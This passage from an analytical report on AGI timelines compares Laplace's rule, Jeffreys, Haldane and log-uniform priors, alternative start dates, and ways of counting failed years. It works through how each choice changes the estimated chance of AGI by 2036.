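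These figures are the chances of reaching the "taxiing" stage described in the introduction that MIRI quotes, when it becomes clear how far away AGI is. They are not the chances of reaching AGI itself. If that stage has to come before AGI, then AGI is at most as likely as the stage to arrive by a given date. Applying the distribution directly to AGI leaves out the time between the two.

For events with clear precursors, Davidson similarly recommends using the rule to predict when unambiguous signs of the event's date will appear, which he thinks is more useful than predicting the event directly. His example is the colonisation of Mars. We can rule it out for the near future because the necessary preparations have not begun, but a rule that uses only the number of failed years would still give it some chance of happening next year.

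## Jeffreys, Haldane and log-uniform priors compared

The time-invariant rule removes the unit of time from the forecast but keeps Laplace's virtual success. Jeffreys' prior contains half a virtual success, and Haldane's contains none. Since there is no real success to count, this difference can move the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 12.5% to 6.5% with Jeffreys' prior or to zero with Haldane's.

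### Flat in one quantity, uneven in another

The uniform prior treats every value of p, the yearly chance of AGI, as equally likely. A forecaster could just as well claim ignorance of the odds, p/(1 − p), or of the average wait, 1/p years, but a prior that is flat in p isn't flat in either. It gives a probability of 1/2 to odds between 0 and 1, but only 1/6 to odds between 1 and 2. For the average wait, it gives a probability of 1/2 to one to two years and 1% to more than a century.

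Suppose another forecaster spreads her belief evenly over average waits of 1 to 1,000 years. She then gives a 90% probability to an average wait of more than a century (own arithmetic). Both forecasters would call themselves ignorant, yet before seeing any evidence, their probabilities for an average wait that long differ by a factor of ninety.

Ada and Byron had a similar disagreement over the chance per decade and the chance per year. Agreeing on a unit of time would have settled their disagreement, but it doesn't settle this one, because p, the odds and the average wait are different ways to describe the same yearly trial.

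### The Jeffreys prior

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, proposed a rule for choosing a prior that gives the same beliefs however the forecaster expresses the parameter. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) explain how he arrived at it in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*. He measured the distance between two parameter values by how differently the data behave under each. This distance stays the same if someone re-expresses the values as odds or waiting times.

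For nearby parameter values, the distance depends on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameter affects the probability of the data. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information.

For a single trial the calculation is short. The logarithm of the chance of success, ln p, has slope 1/p, and the logarithm of the chance of failure, ln(1 − p), has slope −1/(1 − p). The Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

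p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(p(1 − p)).

Its square root gives a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is Beta(½, ½).

If the forecaster switches from p to another quantity q, such as the odds, the chain rule multiplies each slope of the log-likelihood by dp/dq. This multiplies the square root of the Fisher information by |dp/dq|. Converting a probability density from p to q multiplies it by the same factor, so applying Jeffreys' rule to the odds gives the same prior as applying it to p and then converting.

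The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), has half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is ½/(n + 1), or 1/142 after 70 failures, about half of Laplace's 1/72. Under this prior, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 6.4%, compared with 12.3% under the uniform prior (own arithmetic). Davidson found a similar gap when calculating from the end of 2020, with 11% by 2036 under the Jeffreys prior and 20% under Laplace's rule.

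The density of the Jeffreys prior is lowest in the middle and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. It gives values of p below 0.01 a probability of about 6%, while the uniform prior gives them 1%. Seventy failures in a row therefore have an initial probability of about 1 in 15, compared with 1 in 71 under the uniform prior (own arithmetic). This counts in favour of the Jeffreys prior for AGI, although it also gives extra weight to values of p close to 1 without good reason.

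*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) questions whether anyone without real prior knowledge believes that extreme values are much more probable than middling ones. Statisticians choose the Jeffreys prior because it is invariant and performs well over repeated use, not because it describes their beliefs. According to Robert and colleagues, Jeffreys remarked when he first suggested it that one might as well use the uniform prior, and only later called the uniform prior rather unsatisfactory.

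### Waiting for the first success

The Fisher information is an average over all the data an experiment could produce, so it depends on when the experimenter plans to stop. Sun and Berger (2008) give a general formula for this dependence in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*. With one unknown parameter, it multiplies the Jeffreys prior for a fixed number of trials by the square root of the expected number of trials.

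An experimenter who will run 70 trials whatever happens multiplies by a constant, which changes nothing. One who will continue until the first success expects to run 1/p trials, so her prior is

1/√p × 1/√(p(1 − p)) = 1/(p√(1 − p)).

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives the same prior directly and shows that it is improper, because the area under the curve near p = 0 is infinite. In beta notation it is Beta(0, ½), which has no virtual successes. Further failures don't make the area finite, since each one multiplies the density by 1 − p, which is almost 1 near p = 0. A single success does, because it multiplies the density by p. The prior therefore gives no usable forecast until the experiment ends with a success.

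AGI looks more like the second experiment, because nobody decided in 1956 to run exactly 70 yearly trials, and the first success will end the count. However, someone forecasting in 2026 makes her forecast without waiting for AGI.

She could describe her plan as stopping at the first success or after m years, whichever comes first. The expected number of trials is then (1 − (1 − p)^m)/p, which is at most m, so the prior is proper. The table applies Sun and Berger's formula to AGI (own calculations).

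| Plan for ending the count | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|
| After exactly 70 years, whatever happens | 6.4% |
| At the first success, or after 70 years | 5.5% |
| At the first success, or after 1,000 years | 3.3% |
| Only at the first success | 0 |

The record is the same 70 failures in every row. The plans differ, but a forecaster's plans have no effect on AI research.

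Many statisticians consider this dependence on the plan a defect because it conflicts with the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the evidence the data provide about p. Here the likelihood is (1 − p)^70 for every plan. *The Bayesian Way* treats the dependence as a key limitation of Jeffreys priors.

Others defend it. According to *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013), Box and Tiao noticed in 1973 that the two experiments have different Jeffreys priors, and concluded that inferences from them should differ even when the likelihoods are identical. Berger and Wolpert replied in 1984 that this violates the likelihood principle.

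The 2013 paper sides with Box and Tiao, arguing that an uninformative prior should reflect how informative the data are expected to be about each value of the parameter. An experimenter who waits for successes collects more data when successes are rare. The paper also reports that intervals calculated with each experiment's own Jeffreys prior matched their stated reliability much better than intervals calculated with the other experiment's prior.

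This argument is reasonable for someone who wants intervals that are reliable over many completed experiments. It is much less useful for AGI, where there is only one experiment and the forecast has to be made before it ends.

### The scale-invariant prior and the forecast of "never"

Another way to choose a prior is to require that it doesn't depend on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil begin with a forecaster who knows only that the rate of arrivals, λ, is greater than zero. Let f(λ) be her prior density, and suppose that she changes units, so that λ = cλ′. Converting her old prior gives the density c f(cλ′). If she had started in the new units, she would have written f(λ′). For these to be equal whatever the units, we need

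c f(cλ′) = f(λ′) for every c and λ′,

and this holds only if f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ.

The scale-invariant prior is log-uniform, which means it is flat in the logarithm of the rate. It gives rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year the same weight as rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. That seems sensible for a project whose difficulty we might misjudge by several factors of ten.

The closest counterpart for separate trials is a prior that the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932, with a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). It is Beta(0, 0), with no virtual successes or failures. The estimate it gives is the fraction of trials that have succeeded so far, which is zero for AGI. Davidson credits this estimate to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

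The scale-invariant prior gives the same answer. After T years without AGI, each rate keeps a fraction e^(−λT) of its weight, so the posterior is proportional to

e^(−λT)/λ.

The exponential shrinks the weight on high rates but is close to 1 near λ = 0, where the area under 1/λ is infinite. The posterior is therefore still improper. Rates above any positive value have a finite total weight, which is a negligible share of the infinite total, so the formula for the chance of no arrival gives 100% for any period, however long. Sevilla and Erdil call this result absurd.

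Jeffreys found Haldane's prior too extreme, but its infinity didn't trouble him. Robert and colleagues quote his argument that when every observation so far is of one kind, we do give a high probability to the hypothesis that all are of that kind. A single exception rules that hypothesis out and removes the infinity. This reasoning makes some sense for a general law that has survived many tests. But a forecaster who applied Haldane's prior to AGI would have been certain at the end of 1957, after one year without AGI, that it would never arrive.

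### Virtual successes and the exponent a

Sevilla and Erdil fix the forecast by adding a virtual success. This works because it multiplies the weight on each rate λ by λ, which turns the 1/λ prior into a flat one.

They acknowledge that a record with no successes then gets the same forecast as a record with one, and they recommend removing this inconsistency by adding the virtual success in every case. They also note that an extra success has the same effect as Gott's assumption that the observer arrives at a random time. This gives some independent support for adding exactly one, but only if there is nothing special about when someone asks about AGI.

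Adding one success is not the only possible repair. Suppose that the prior is proportional to λ^(a − 1), where a is the number of virtual successes and may be a fraction. After T failed years, the posterior is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−λT), and the area under this curve is proportional to 1/T^a. After another t years without AGI, T becomes T + t. Dividing the second area by the first gives

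chance of no arrival in the next t years = (T/(T + t))^a = (1 + t/T)^(−a).

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent a. Davidson had found in simulations that the number of virtual successes matches the Pareto exponent, and the calculation explains this match for continuous time.

The table gives the results for T = 70 (own arithmetic).

| Virtual successes (a) | Prior on the rate | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Median further wait |
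|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | λ | 23.4% | 29 years |
| 1 | flat | 12.5% | 70 years |
| ½ | 1/√λ | 6.5% | 210 years |
| 0.1 | 1/λ^0.9 | 1.3% | about 72,000 years |
| 0 | 1/λ | 0 | no arrival |

All these forecasts depend only on t/T, so changing the unit of time does not affect them. A change of units multiplies the prior λ^(a − 1) by a constant, which cancels when the forecaster normalizes the posterior. The derivation of 1/λ singles out a = 0 only because it requires the density to stay exactly the same, including that constant. The constant in an improper prior has no meaning, so this requirement is stricter than the forecast needs, and invariance to units does not determine the value of a.

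The value of a that the Jeffreys rule gives again depends on how the observation ends. Counting arrivals over a fixed period gives the prior 1/√λ, or a = ½, while timing the first arrival gives 1/λ, or a = 0. Robert and colleagues point out that both priors appear in Jeffreys's book. He first used 1/λ because it does not depend on the unit, and later justified 1/√λ because it gives a proper posterior whatever the data.

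Jeffreys also wrote that an ordinary change of prior has about as much effect as one extra observation. This is true here, but the size of the effect depends on whether the observation is a success or a failure. One more failure lowers Laplace's estimate for the next year from 1/72 to 1/73, whereas removing half a virtual success roughly halves it.

Davidson tried to choose the number of virtual successes by asking how quickly a reasonable person would lose confidence. If she initially gives each year of research a 1-in-100 chance of producing AGI, then after 50 years without success, her estimate for the next year falls to 1 in 600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1 in 200 with 0.5, 1 in 150 with one, and 1 in 105 with ten. He finds the drop to 1 in 600 much too large and the drop to 1 in 105 much too small, and prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

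He also thinks p is more likely to lie between 0 and 1 in 10,000 than between 1 and 2 in 10,000. This would rule out values of a above 1, but he doesn't give the argument much weight. Both arguments rest on intuitions, but these are at least intuitions about research projects, unlike the argument from invariance.

The choice between half a virtual success and one matters much less for a forecaster who starts with a lower chance of success. In Davidson's framework, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/a), where 1/N is the chance on the first trial and a is the number of virtual successes. Laplace and Jeffreys both have N = 2, so after 70 failures, halving a almost doubles the denominator. With N = 300, the same change raises the denominator only from 370 to 440 (own arithmetic). Davidson calculates that with N = 300, starting from the end of 2020, the chance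 of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one virtual success and 3.6% with half.

### Log-uniform priors with limits

A forecaster who likes the log-uniform prior but rejects the implication that AGI will never arrive can also keep the 1/λ density and exclude extremely low rates. If she is confident that the rate is at least 1 in 1,000 a year, the total weight is finite and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 5.8%. With a minimum rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance is 3.0%.

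Lowering the floor adds weight to rates that are almost irrelevant to the next ten years. After 70 failed years, the total weight left is roughly

ln(1/(70 × floor)) − 0.58,

where 0.58 is a mathematical constant (Euler's) rounded to two places. The next ten years would remove about ln(80/70), or 0.13, from this total. Each tenfold cut in the floor adds 2.3 to the total and leaves the 0.13 almost unchanged, so the forecast falls slowly towards zero. It doesn't reach 1% until the floor is about 1 in 80 million a year (own arithmetic).

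The upper limit on the rate hardly matters, because 70 failures have ruled out high rates. Lowering the limit from one arrival a year to one in 20 years only reduces the 5.8% to 5.6% (own arithmetic).

The forecaster could instead make the total time from 1956 to AGI log-uniform, with an upper limit of b years. Her belief is then flat in the logarithm of the arrival time itself. After 70 failed years, all the remaining probability lies between 70 and b, so

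chance of AGI in the next ten years = ln(80/70)/ln(b/70).

The table compares the two approaches (own arithmetic).

| Quantity with a log-uniform prior | Limit | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | at least 1 in 100 a year | 16.9% | 40 years |
| Rate | at least 1 in 1,000 a year | 5.8% | 170 years |
| Rate | at least 1 in 10,000 a year | 3.0% | about 600 years |
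| Total time from 1956 | at most 200 years | 12.7% | 48 years |
| Total time from 1956 | at most 1,000 years | 5.0% | 195 years |
| Total time from 1956 | at most 10,000 years | 2.7% | 767 years |

Whether she chooses the rate or the total time, her probability depends almost entirely on the limit she sets on how difficult AGI could be. To match the time-invariant rule's 12.5%, she needs a minimum rate of about 1 in 170 a year or a maximum total time of about 204 years (own arithmetic). Setting that maximum would mean being certain that AGI will arrive by about 2160.

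A maximum total time also acts as a deadline, and as it approaches, the chance of AGI arriving in each coming year rises because the remaining probability has less time to fit into. With a limit of 200 years, this rise begins around 2030 (own arithmetic), even though nothing about AI would have changed. With a limit of 10,000 years, it would begin more than three thousand years from now.

Davidson argues that a distribution should have an end-point only if there is a reason for it, because an arbitrary end-point gives arbitrary yearly chances. For most of his report he has no such reason for an end-point in time. He does use a log-uniform distribution over the computing power needed for AGI, and considers as a natural upper limit the total computation done in the brains of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons. A forecaster who chooses 1,000 years because it is a round number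 has no comparable reason for her 5%.

### Whether any of these priors expresses ignorance

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* points out that someone who believed her prior would be willing to bet on it. In 1956, for example, she could have bet that the average wait for AGI was more than a century. The uniform prior gives this a probability of 1% and the Jeffreys prior about 6%. A log-uniform prior on rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 a year gives it one third, and lowering the minimum rate to 1 in 10,000 raises this to one half (own arithmetic). Someone truly ignorant has no reason to prefer any of these odds to the others, but she has to choose a prior to get a forecast.

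The 70 failures since 1956 are strong evidence against high rates but barely any evidence for one low rate over another, so the relative weights of the low rates still depend on the prior. There are too few data here to rely on the usual defence of an uninformative prior, which is that enough data will make the choice unimportant.

None of the four priors avoids this problem, but some handle it better than others. The scale-invariant prior satisfies the strictest invariance condition but is useless until AGI has arrived once. The Jeffreys prior is the only one that doesn't depend on whether the forecaster works with p, the odds or the average wait, but it does depend on when she planned to stop counting. The uniform prior is simple and doesn't depend on her stopping plan, but it gives very little weight to long projects. A log-uniform prior with limits spreads its weight more sensibly over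 projects of very different lengths and requires the forecaster to state how hard she thinks AGI could be, so it is probably the best of the four if she can defend her limits.

If she has no such limits, values of a between ½ and 1 are the easiest to defend, and they put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 between 6.5% and 12.5%. The case for those values of a depends on Davidson's judgement of how quickly failure should reduce confidence in a research project, which someone who knew nothing about research projects could not make.

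## When to start counting

The forecasts so far all count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, but other starting years are also reasonable. The yearly chance is roughly one divided by the number of years counted, so counting half as many years about doubles it.

### The same rule from six dates

The table applies Laplace's rule to six start dates, counting the year after each as the first possible failure (own arithmetic). Davidson discusses the first five but does not use the sixth, 2012. That is the usual date for the start of the boom in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

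| Start date | What began | Failed years to 2026 | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | Efforts to automate work | 7,026 | 0.01% | 0.14% | 9053 |
| 1650 | Attempts to express reasoning in symbols | 376 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 2403 |
| 1945 | Digital computers | 81 | 1.2% | 10.9% | 2108 |
| 1956 | AI as a research field | 70 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 2097 |
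| 2000 | Affordable computing power comparable to a brain | 26 | 3.6% | 27.0% | 2053 |
| 2012 | The deep learning boom | 14 | 6.3% | 40.0% | 2041 |

The ten-year chance of AGI is nearly 300 times as high with the latest start date as with the earliest. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles the chance, a slightly larger effect than that of replacing Laplace's prior with Jeffreys'. A forecaster who makes both changes, using half a virtual success and very short time steps, gets a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 (own arithmetic).

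In 2021, Davidson did a similar exercise with start dates of 1800 (for the Industrial Revolution), 1956 and 2000. Counting failures up to the end of 2020, he got a chance of AGI by the end of 2036 of between 7% and 43%. He did not trust these figures, because Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, but they show how much the rule depends on the start date. The same three dates now give 4.2%, 12.3% and 27% (own arithmetic).

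The figure for a 2000 start has fallen by 16 percentage points since Davidson's calculation. The six extra failures account for about five of those points, and the shorter period accounts for the rest. With a 1956 start, the six failures lower the figure by only one point, because they are a much smaller addition to a record of 64 failures than to a record of 20. A forecaster who starts counting late therefore has to revise the estimate much faster as the years pass.

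### What makes a good start date

Davidson's criterion is that failure to develop AGI before the start date should be very weak evidence about the chance of success after it. This criterion can rule out dates that are too late, but not dates that are too early. For example, failure before 5000 BC is clearly no evidence about AI research, so 5000 BC and all earlier dates meet the criterion.

Very early start dates conflict with Laplace's assumption that p, the probability of AGI arriving in a given year, is the same in every year counted. The count should therefore start early enough to include every informative failure, but late enough that the years counted are reasonably similar.

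Davidson imagines someone starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate parts of their work since society began and AGI would complete the project. But as Epoch AI points out, this implies that AGI was as likely to be built in any ancient year as it is today. Nobody could have built AGI in 3000 BC, however easy it might prove for modern researchers, so that year's failure doesn't help us tell whether the project is easy or hard. Laplace's rule nevertheless gives it as much weight as a failure in 2026.

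According to Davidson, philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around **1650**. Their aim was closer to AI's, but they had no machine that could carry it out. Of the 376 failures since 1650, 295 came before the digital computer.

**1945** is a possible start date because there was by then a machine on which someone could have tried to build AGI. AI was not an organised field until 1956, so it is doubtful that the years before then count as real attempts, but including them lowers the ten-year chance of AGI by only 1.5 percentage points.

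Counting can start in **1956** because no research field was trying to build AGI before then, which makes earlier failures weak evidence. The years after 1956 are less alike than the rule assumes, even if researchers were seriously attempting AGI in all of them. Davidson accepts that AGI could not have arrived in the first three years of effort. He suggests that someone who thinks the field had no chance in its first decade could start in 1966, which raises the ten-year chance of AGI to 14.1% (own arithmetic). He admits that this is only a partial fix, since the true chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero in 1966.

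The case for starting in 2000 depends on an estimate of how much computing power matches the human brain. Davidson uses his colleague Joe Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 basic arithmetic operations per second, and takes 2000 as roughly the first year in which someone could buy that much for $1 billion. If AGI needs about as much computing power as a brain, researchers had no realistic chance before then, and the failures from 1957 to 2000 are uninformative. If a well-designed program could work with much less, those failures are evidence and 2000 is too late a start.

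The start year is also uncertain. Davidson reports that the price of computing fell by a factor of about 10^11 between 1956 and 2020, or about tenfold every six years. If matching the brain takes ten times Carlsmith's figure, or if no one would have paid more than $100 million, the start moves to about 2006 and the ten-year chance rises from 27% to 32% (own arithmetic).

A forecaster who starts counting in 2012 has to believe that the previous 56 years of research reveal almost nothing about how hard AGI is. That might be true if the older methods could never have produced AGI and deep learning can. But this argument uses knowledge of which methods succeeded, and Davidson excludes all evidence about the methods and achievements of AI research. The person he imagines going into isolation in 1956 would never have heard of deep learning. He also excludes estimates of the computing power needed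 for AGI, so the case for 2000 is hard to reconcile with his own rules.

The year 1956 fits the two conditions best for someone who knows as little as Laplace's rule assumes. The arguments for 2000 and 2012 may be good, but they rely on some knowledge of AI. Someone who accepts them could use that knowledge to estimate the difficulty of AGI directly.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah faced the same problem when he considered whether the AI safety community would succeed in influencing AI researchers. He noted that one could start counting from Dartmouth or from the 2014 publication of *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of advanced AI, which felt to him like the first real attempt to reach those researchers. The later date would make a forecaster far more optimistic, but Shah added that he might be overlooking many failed attempts before 2014. The start date thus depends on which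 earlier efforts count as attempts, and people can easily disagree about that.

### Giving ancient years less weight

A forecaster who starts counting very early can give some years more weight than others. Davidson weights each year by how much technological progress it might have brought. He scales the weights so that the years from 1956 to 2020 average one trial each, then adds up the weights of all the years before 1956.

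Davidson tries three measures. The first is the world's population, on the assumption that twice as many people make twice as much progress. The second is the yearly percentage growth of the world economy. The third is the percentage growth of output per person in France, which has usable records and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He considers this last measure the most relevant but also the most uncertain. Population is the least relevant, although it is the best measured.

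The table gives his results for a start in 5000 BC. The figures for the end of 2026 are this report's own calculations, with each year since 2020 counted as one trial.

| Measure used for the weights | Effective trials before 1956 | Laplace's rule, from the end of 2020 | Laplace's rule, from the end of 2026 | First-trial probability of 1/300, from the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
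| Economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| French output per person | 139 | 7.3% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| No weight before 1956 | 0 | 20% | 12.3% | 4.2% |

The weighting reduces nearly 7,000 early years to between 139 and 220 trials, so an average early year counts for between a fiftieth and a thirtieth of a modern one. Under Laplace's rule, this raises the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 from 0.14% to about 4%, which is still a third of the chance when counting starts in 1956.

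The weights for the early years are probably still too high. A decade of fast growth in the nineteenth century counts as several attempts at AGI, although nobody had a computer and hardly anyone was trying. General technological progress may have made AGI possible later, but that does not mean it could have produced AGI at the time.

Davidson concludes that starting the count in 5000 BC, with the years weighted, gives a 1% to 7% chance of AGI by 2036, however optimistic the forecaster was initially. With half a virtual success, the range is 1% to 5%. He takes this as a reason to avoid the upper end of his own estimates, but not to go below about 1%.

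Choosing an earlier start date is also equivalent to choosing a lower first-trial probability. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n), which depends only on the sum N + n. In Davidson's example, someone who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures has the same beliefs as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none.

Applying Laplace's rule from 5000 BC, with 139 effective trials before 1956, is the same as starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/141. Applying it from 1650 with unweighted years is the same as starting in 1956 at 1/308 (own arithmetic), close to Davidson's preferred value of 1/300. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about whether seventeenth-century philosophers were working on AI and still make nearly identical forecasts.

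### Giving weight to more than one date

A forecaster who can't decide between 1956 and 2000 could use both, initially treating each date as equally likely to be right. Averaging the two forecasts, 12.3% and 27.0%, gives 19.7%, but this leaves out what the record implies about which date is right.

Laplace's rule from 1956 gave 70 failures in a row a probability of 1/71. The rule from 2000 gave 26 failures a probability of 1/27. It treats AGI as impossible before its start date, so the earlier failures don't count against it. Multiplying the equal initial weights by these probabilities and scaling them to add up to one gives

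weight on 2000 = (1/27)/(1/27 + 1/71) = 71/98 = 72%.

The other 28% stays on 1956, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 becomes

0.72 × 27.0% + 0.28 × 12.3% = 23%.

The record has thus moved the forecast up, from 19.7% to 23%, even though it consists entirely of failures (own arithmetic).

Davidson argues that a forecaster has to update the weights in this way. In a variant of his button example, Alex gives equal weight to the hypothesis that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and the hypothesis that no press ever will. Alex refuses to change these weights, so he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound. This implies that three silent presses in a row have a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. But he also gives a 50% probability to the button never making a sound, and three silent presses can't be less likely than that, so his beliefs contradict each other. A forecaster who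 keeps fixed weights on two start dates has the same problem.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on when the forecaster chose her weights. If in 1956 she had given half the weight to the rule that starts counting in 2000, that rule's share would have grown to 98% by the end of 2000, because AGI had not arrived during the 44 years in which the rule gave it no chance. The share would since have fallen to 72%, because the rule gave AGI a high chance in each of the following years and AGI still did not arrive.

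Suppose she instead chose equal weights at the end of 2000, already knowing about the first 44 failures. The rule starting in 1956 would then have given 26 more failures a probability of 45/71, or 63%, while the rule starting in 2000 would have given them 1/27, or 4%. The weight on 2000 would now be 5.5%, and the ten-year chance of AGI would be 13.2% (own arithmetic). The record since 2000 therefore counts strongly against the later start date, whose advantage comes entirely from the years before 2000.

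This gives an unfair advantage to start dates picked after the fact. An extreme example is a rule that starts at the end of 2026. If it and the 1956 rule began with equal weights, it would end up with almost 99% of the weight because it has no failures to count. It would give a 50% chance of AGI in 2027 and a 91% chance by the end of 2036, and the mixture of the two rules would give about 90% by the end of 2036 (own arithmetic). Anyone could use the same method to make AGI look imminent by announcing that serious work had only just begun.

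Davidson guards against this by requiring that the initial weights ignore the failure to develop AGI so far. The forecaster has to ask how much weight the year 2000 deserved in 1956. Someone at Dartmouth could have suspected that existing machines were far too weak, but she would have needed a good estimate of the brain's computing power and a forecast of computer prices more than four decades ahead to name the year 2000. An initial weight of one half on 2000 is therefore hard to justify.

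If a 2000 start has an initial weight of 5%, its current weight is 12% and the ten-year chance of AGI is 14.1%. Davidson's central estimate puts 15% on a late start and 85% on 1956. With 2000 as the late date, those weights give a ten-year chance of 17% under Laplace's rule (own arithmetic). His high-end estimate puts 80% on late starts.

The shift towards later dates is reasonable if the forecaster had reasons for them that don't depend on the failures those dates exclude. Computing power provides such a reason for a later date, but not for an exact year. Adding 2012 to the mixture is harder to defend, because nobody could have picked that year in 1956. If all three dates start with equal weight, 2012 ends up with 57% of the total and raises the ten-year chance to 33% (own arithmetic).

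### Why the date matters less when early success was unlikely

The start date matters so much under Laplace's rule because the low probability it gives AGI comes almost entirely from the number of failures counted since then. The number of failures matters less to a forecaster who already thought AGI was very hard in the first year, because she has another reason to give it a low probability.

The table shows Davidson's calculations of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, starting from the end of 2020 with one virtual success. The row for 1/2 is this report's own calculation, using Laplace's rule from the same date.

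| First-trial probability | 5000 BC | 1650 | 1945 | 1956 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.23% | 4.1% | 17% | 20% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 0.23% | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles the chance under Laplace's rule. It raises the chance by about a third if the first-trial probability is 1/100, and makes no visible difference if it is 1/1,000. At the end of 2026, the later start removes 44 failures from the denominator of 1/(N + n). This reduces the denominator from 72 to 28 under Laplace's rule, but only from 370 to 326 with N = 300 (own arithmetic). The change is small when N is large because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from either 26 or 70 years of failure.

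Starting the count in 5000 BC still gives a tiny chance in every row, because 7,000 unweighted failures outweigh even an initial estimate of one in a thousand. Davidson finds that, among start dates from 1945 onwards, a late one raises only the top of his preferred range, from 9% to 12%.

The start date matters more if the forecaster measures effort by research done instead of calendar years. With that measure, Davidson's high-end estimate rises from 15% to 25% when he moves the start to 2000. Because research has grown quickly, the record contains more trials and the failures before 2000 are stronger evidence against AGI, so removing them has a larger effect.

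A low first-trial probability also largely removes the problem with mixing dates. With N = 300, the rule starting in 1956 gave its 70 failures a probability of 81%, and the rule starting in 2000 gave its 26 failures a probability of 92%, so equal initial weights shift only to 47% and 53%. The chance of AGI within ten years is 2.6% from 1956, 3.0% from 2000 and 2.8% for the mixture, and starting in 2012 raises it only to 3.1% (own arithmetic). If early success was as unlikely as Davidson thinks, a forecaster counting calendar years can safely use 1956 and focus on estimating the first-trial probability.

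## What counts as a failed year and what counts as AGI

Even with the start date fixed at 1956, getting 1/72 requires counting each of the 70 years since then as a real attempt at AGI that failed. That count is open to dispute, because some years may deserve little weight and several prominent people claimed in 2026 that AGI had already arrived.

### Years that were not real attempts

A year without AGI is evidence about p, the yearly chance of success, only if AGI could have arrived that year and someone was trying to build it. Otherwise the year was certain to end without AGI whatever the value of p, so updating on it leaves the weight on every value of p unchanged. A year of weaker effort counts as part of a failed year. If it had half the usual chance of success, updating multiplies the weight on each value of p by 1 − p/2, and for small p two such years have almost the same effect as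 one ordinary failure.

The obvious candidates for removal are the "AI winters", periods from the 1970s to the 1990s when funders lost confidence in AI and cut their support. Their dates are loose, but suppose they add up to twelve years. Dropping them leaves 58 failures and raises the chance for the next year to 1/60. Someone more sceptical might count only half the years, arguing that researchers spent much of their time on narrow applications. That leaves 35 failures and a chance of 1/37.

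The table shows how these choices change the longer forecast (own arithmetic). The last column assumes that real attempts will make up the same share of future years as they did of past years.

| Years counted | Failures | Chance for the next real attempt | Chance by the end of 2036, if every future year counts | Chance by the end of 2036, if future years count as often as past ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
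| All 70 | 70 | 1/72 | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| All but twelve lean years | 58 | 1/60 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Half | 35 | 1/37 | 21.7% | 12.2% |

The case for dropping the lean years is that a field with little money and few people had a much lower chance than usual of building AGI. Counting each of those years as a full failure overstates the evidence that AGI is hard to build.

One objection to excluding the AI winters is that research slowed but never stopped. Davidson defines a trial as a calendar year of sustained research effort, and adds in a footnote that a year with no research contains no trial. By that standard, each winter year might count as less than one trial, but more than zero. Halving the number of trials is harder to defend, because his definition of AGI allows a collection of narrower systems, so work on narrow applications was part of the attempt to build AGI.

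A more serious objection is that a forecaster who drops past winters should also expect future ones. The last column shows that the two adjustments almost cancel out. Dropping the winters raises the forecast only for someone who has a reason to think they are over. Current spending on AI is a good reason to think so for the next few years, but Laplace's rule is supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

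To be consistent, an analyst who discounts lean years should also give extra weight to unusually busy ones. Suppose that the twelve lean years count as zero attempts and each year from 2023 onwards counts as five. The record then contains 74 failures, slightly more than before, but 2027 also contains five attempts. The chance of AGI in 2027 is therefore 5/80, or 6.3%, and the chance by the end of 2036 rises to 40% (own arithmetic).

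When Davidson counted researchers' work or computing power instead of years, his Laplace estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%. The 71% came from counting researchers' work, and he trusted it no more than his other Laplace figures.

### The same chance for easy and hard milestones

Laplace's rule uses only the number of failures. Anything that people have sought since 1956 without success therefore gets a 1/72 chance of being achieved in 2027, however modest or ambitious.

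Davidson's definition requires AGI to cost no more than a human doing the same work. A looser milestone would allow a thousand times that cost, and a stricter one would allow only a thousandth of it. If none of the three has been reached by the end of 2026, the rule gives each a 12.3% chance of being reached by the end of 2036 and a median date of 2097.

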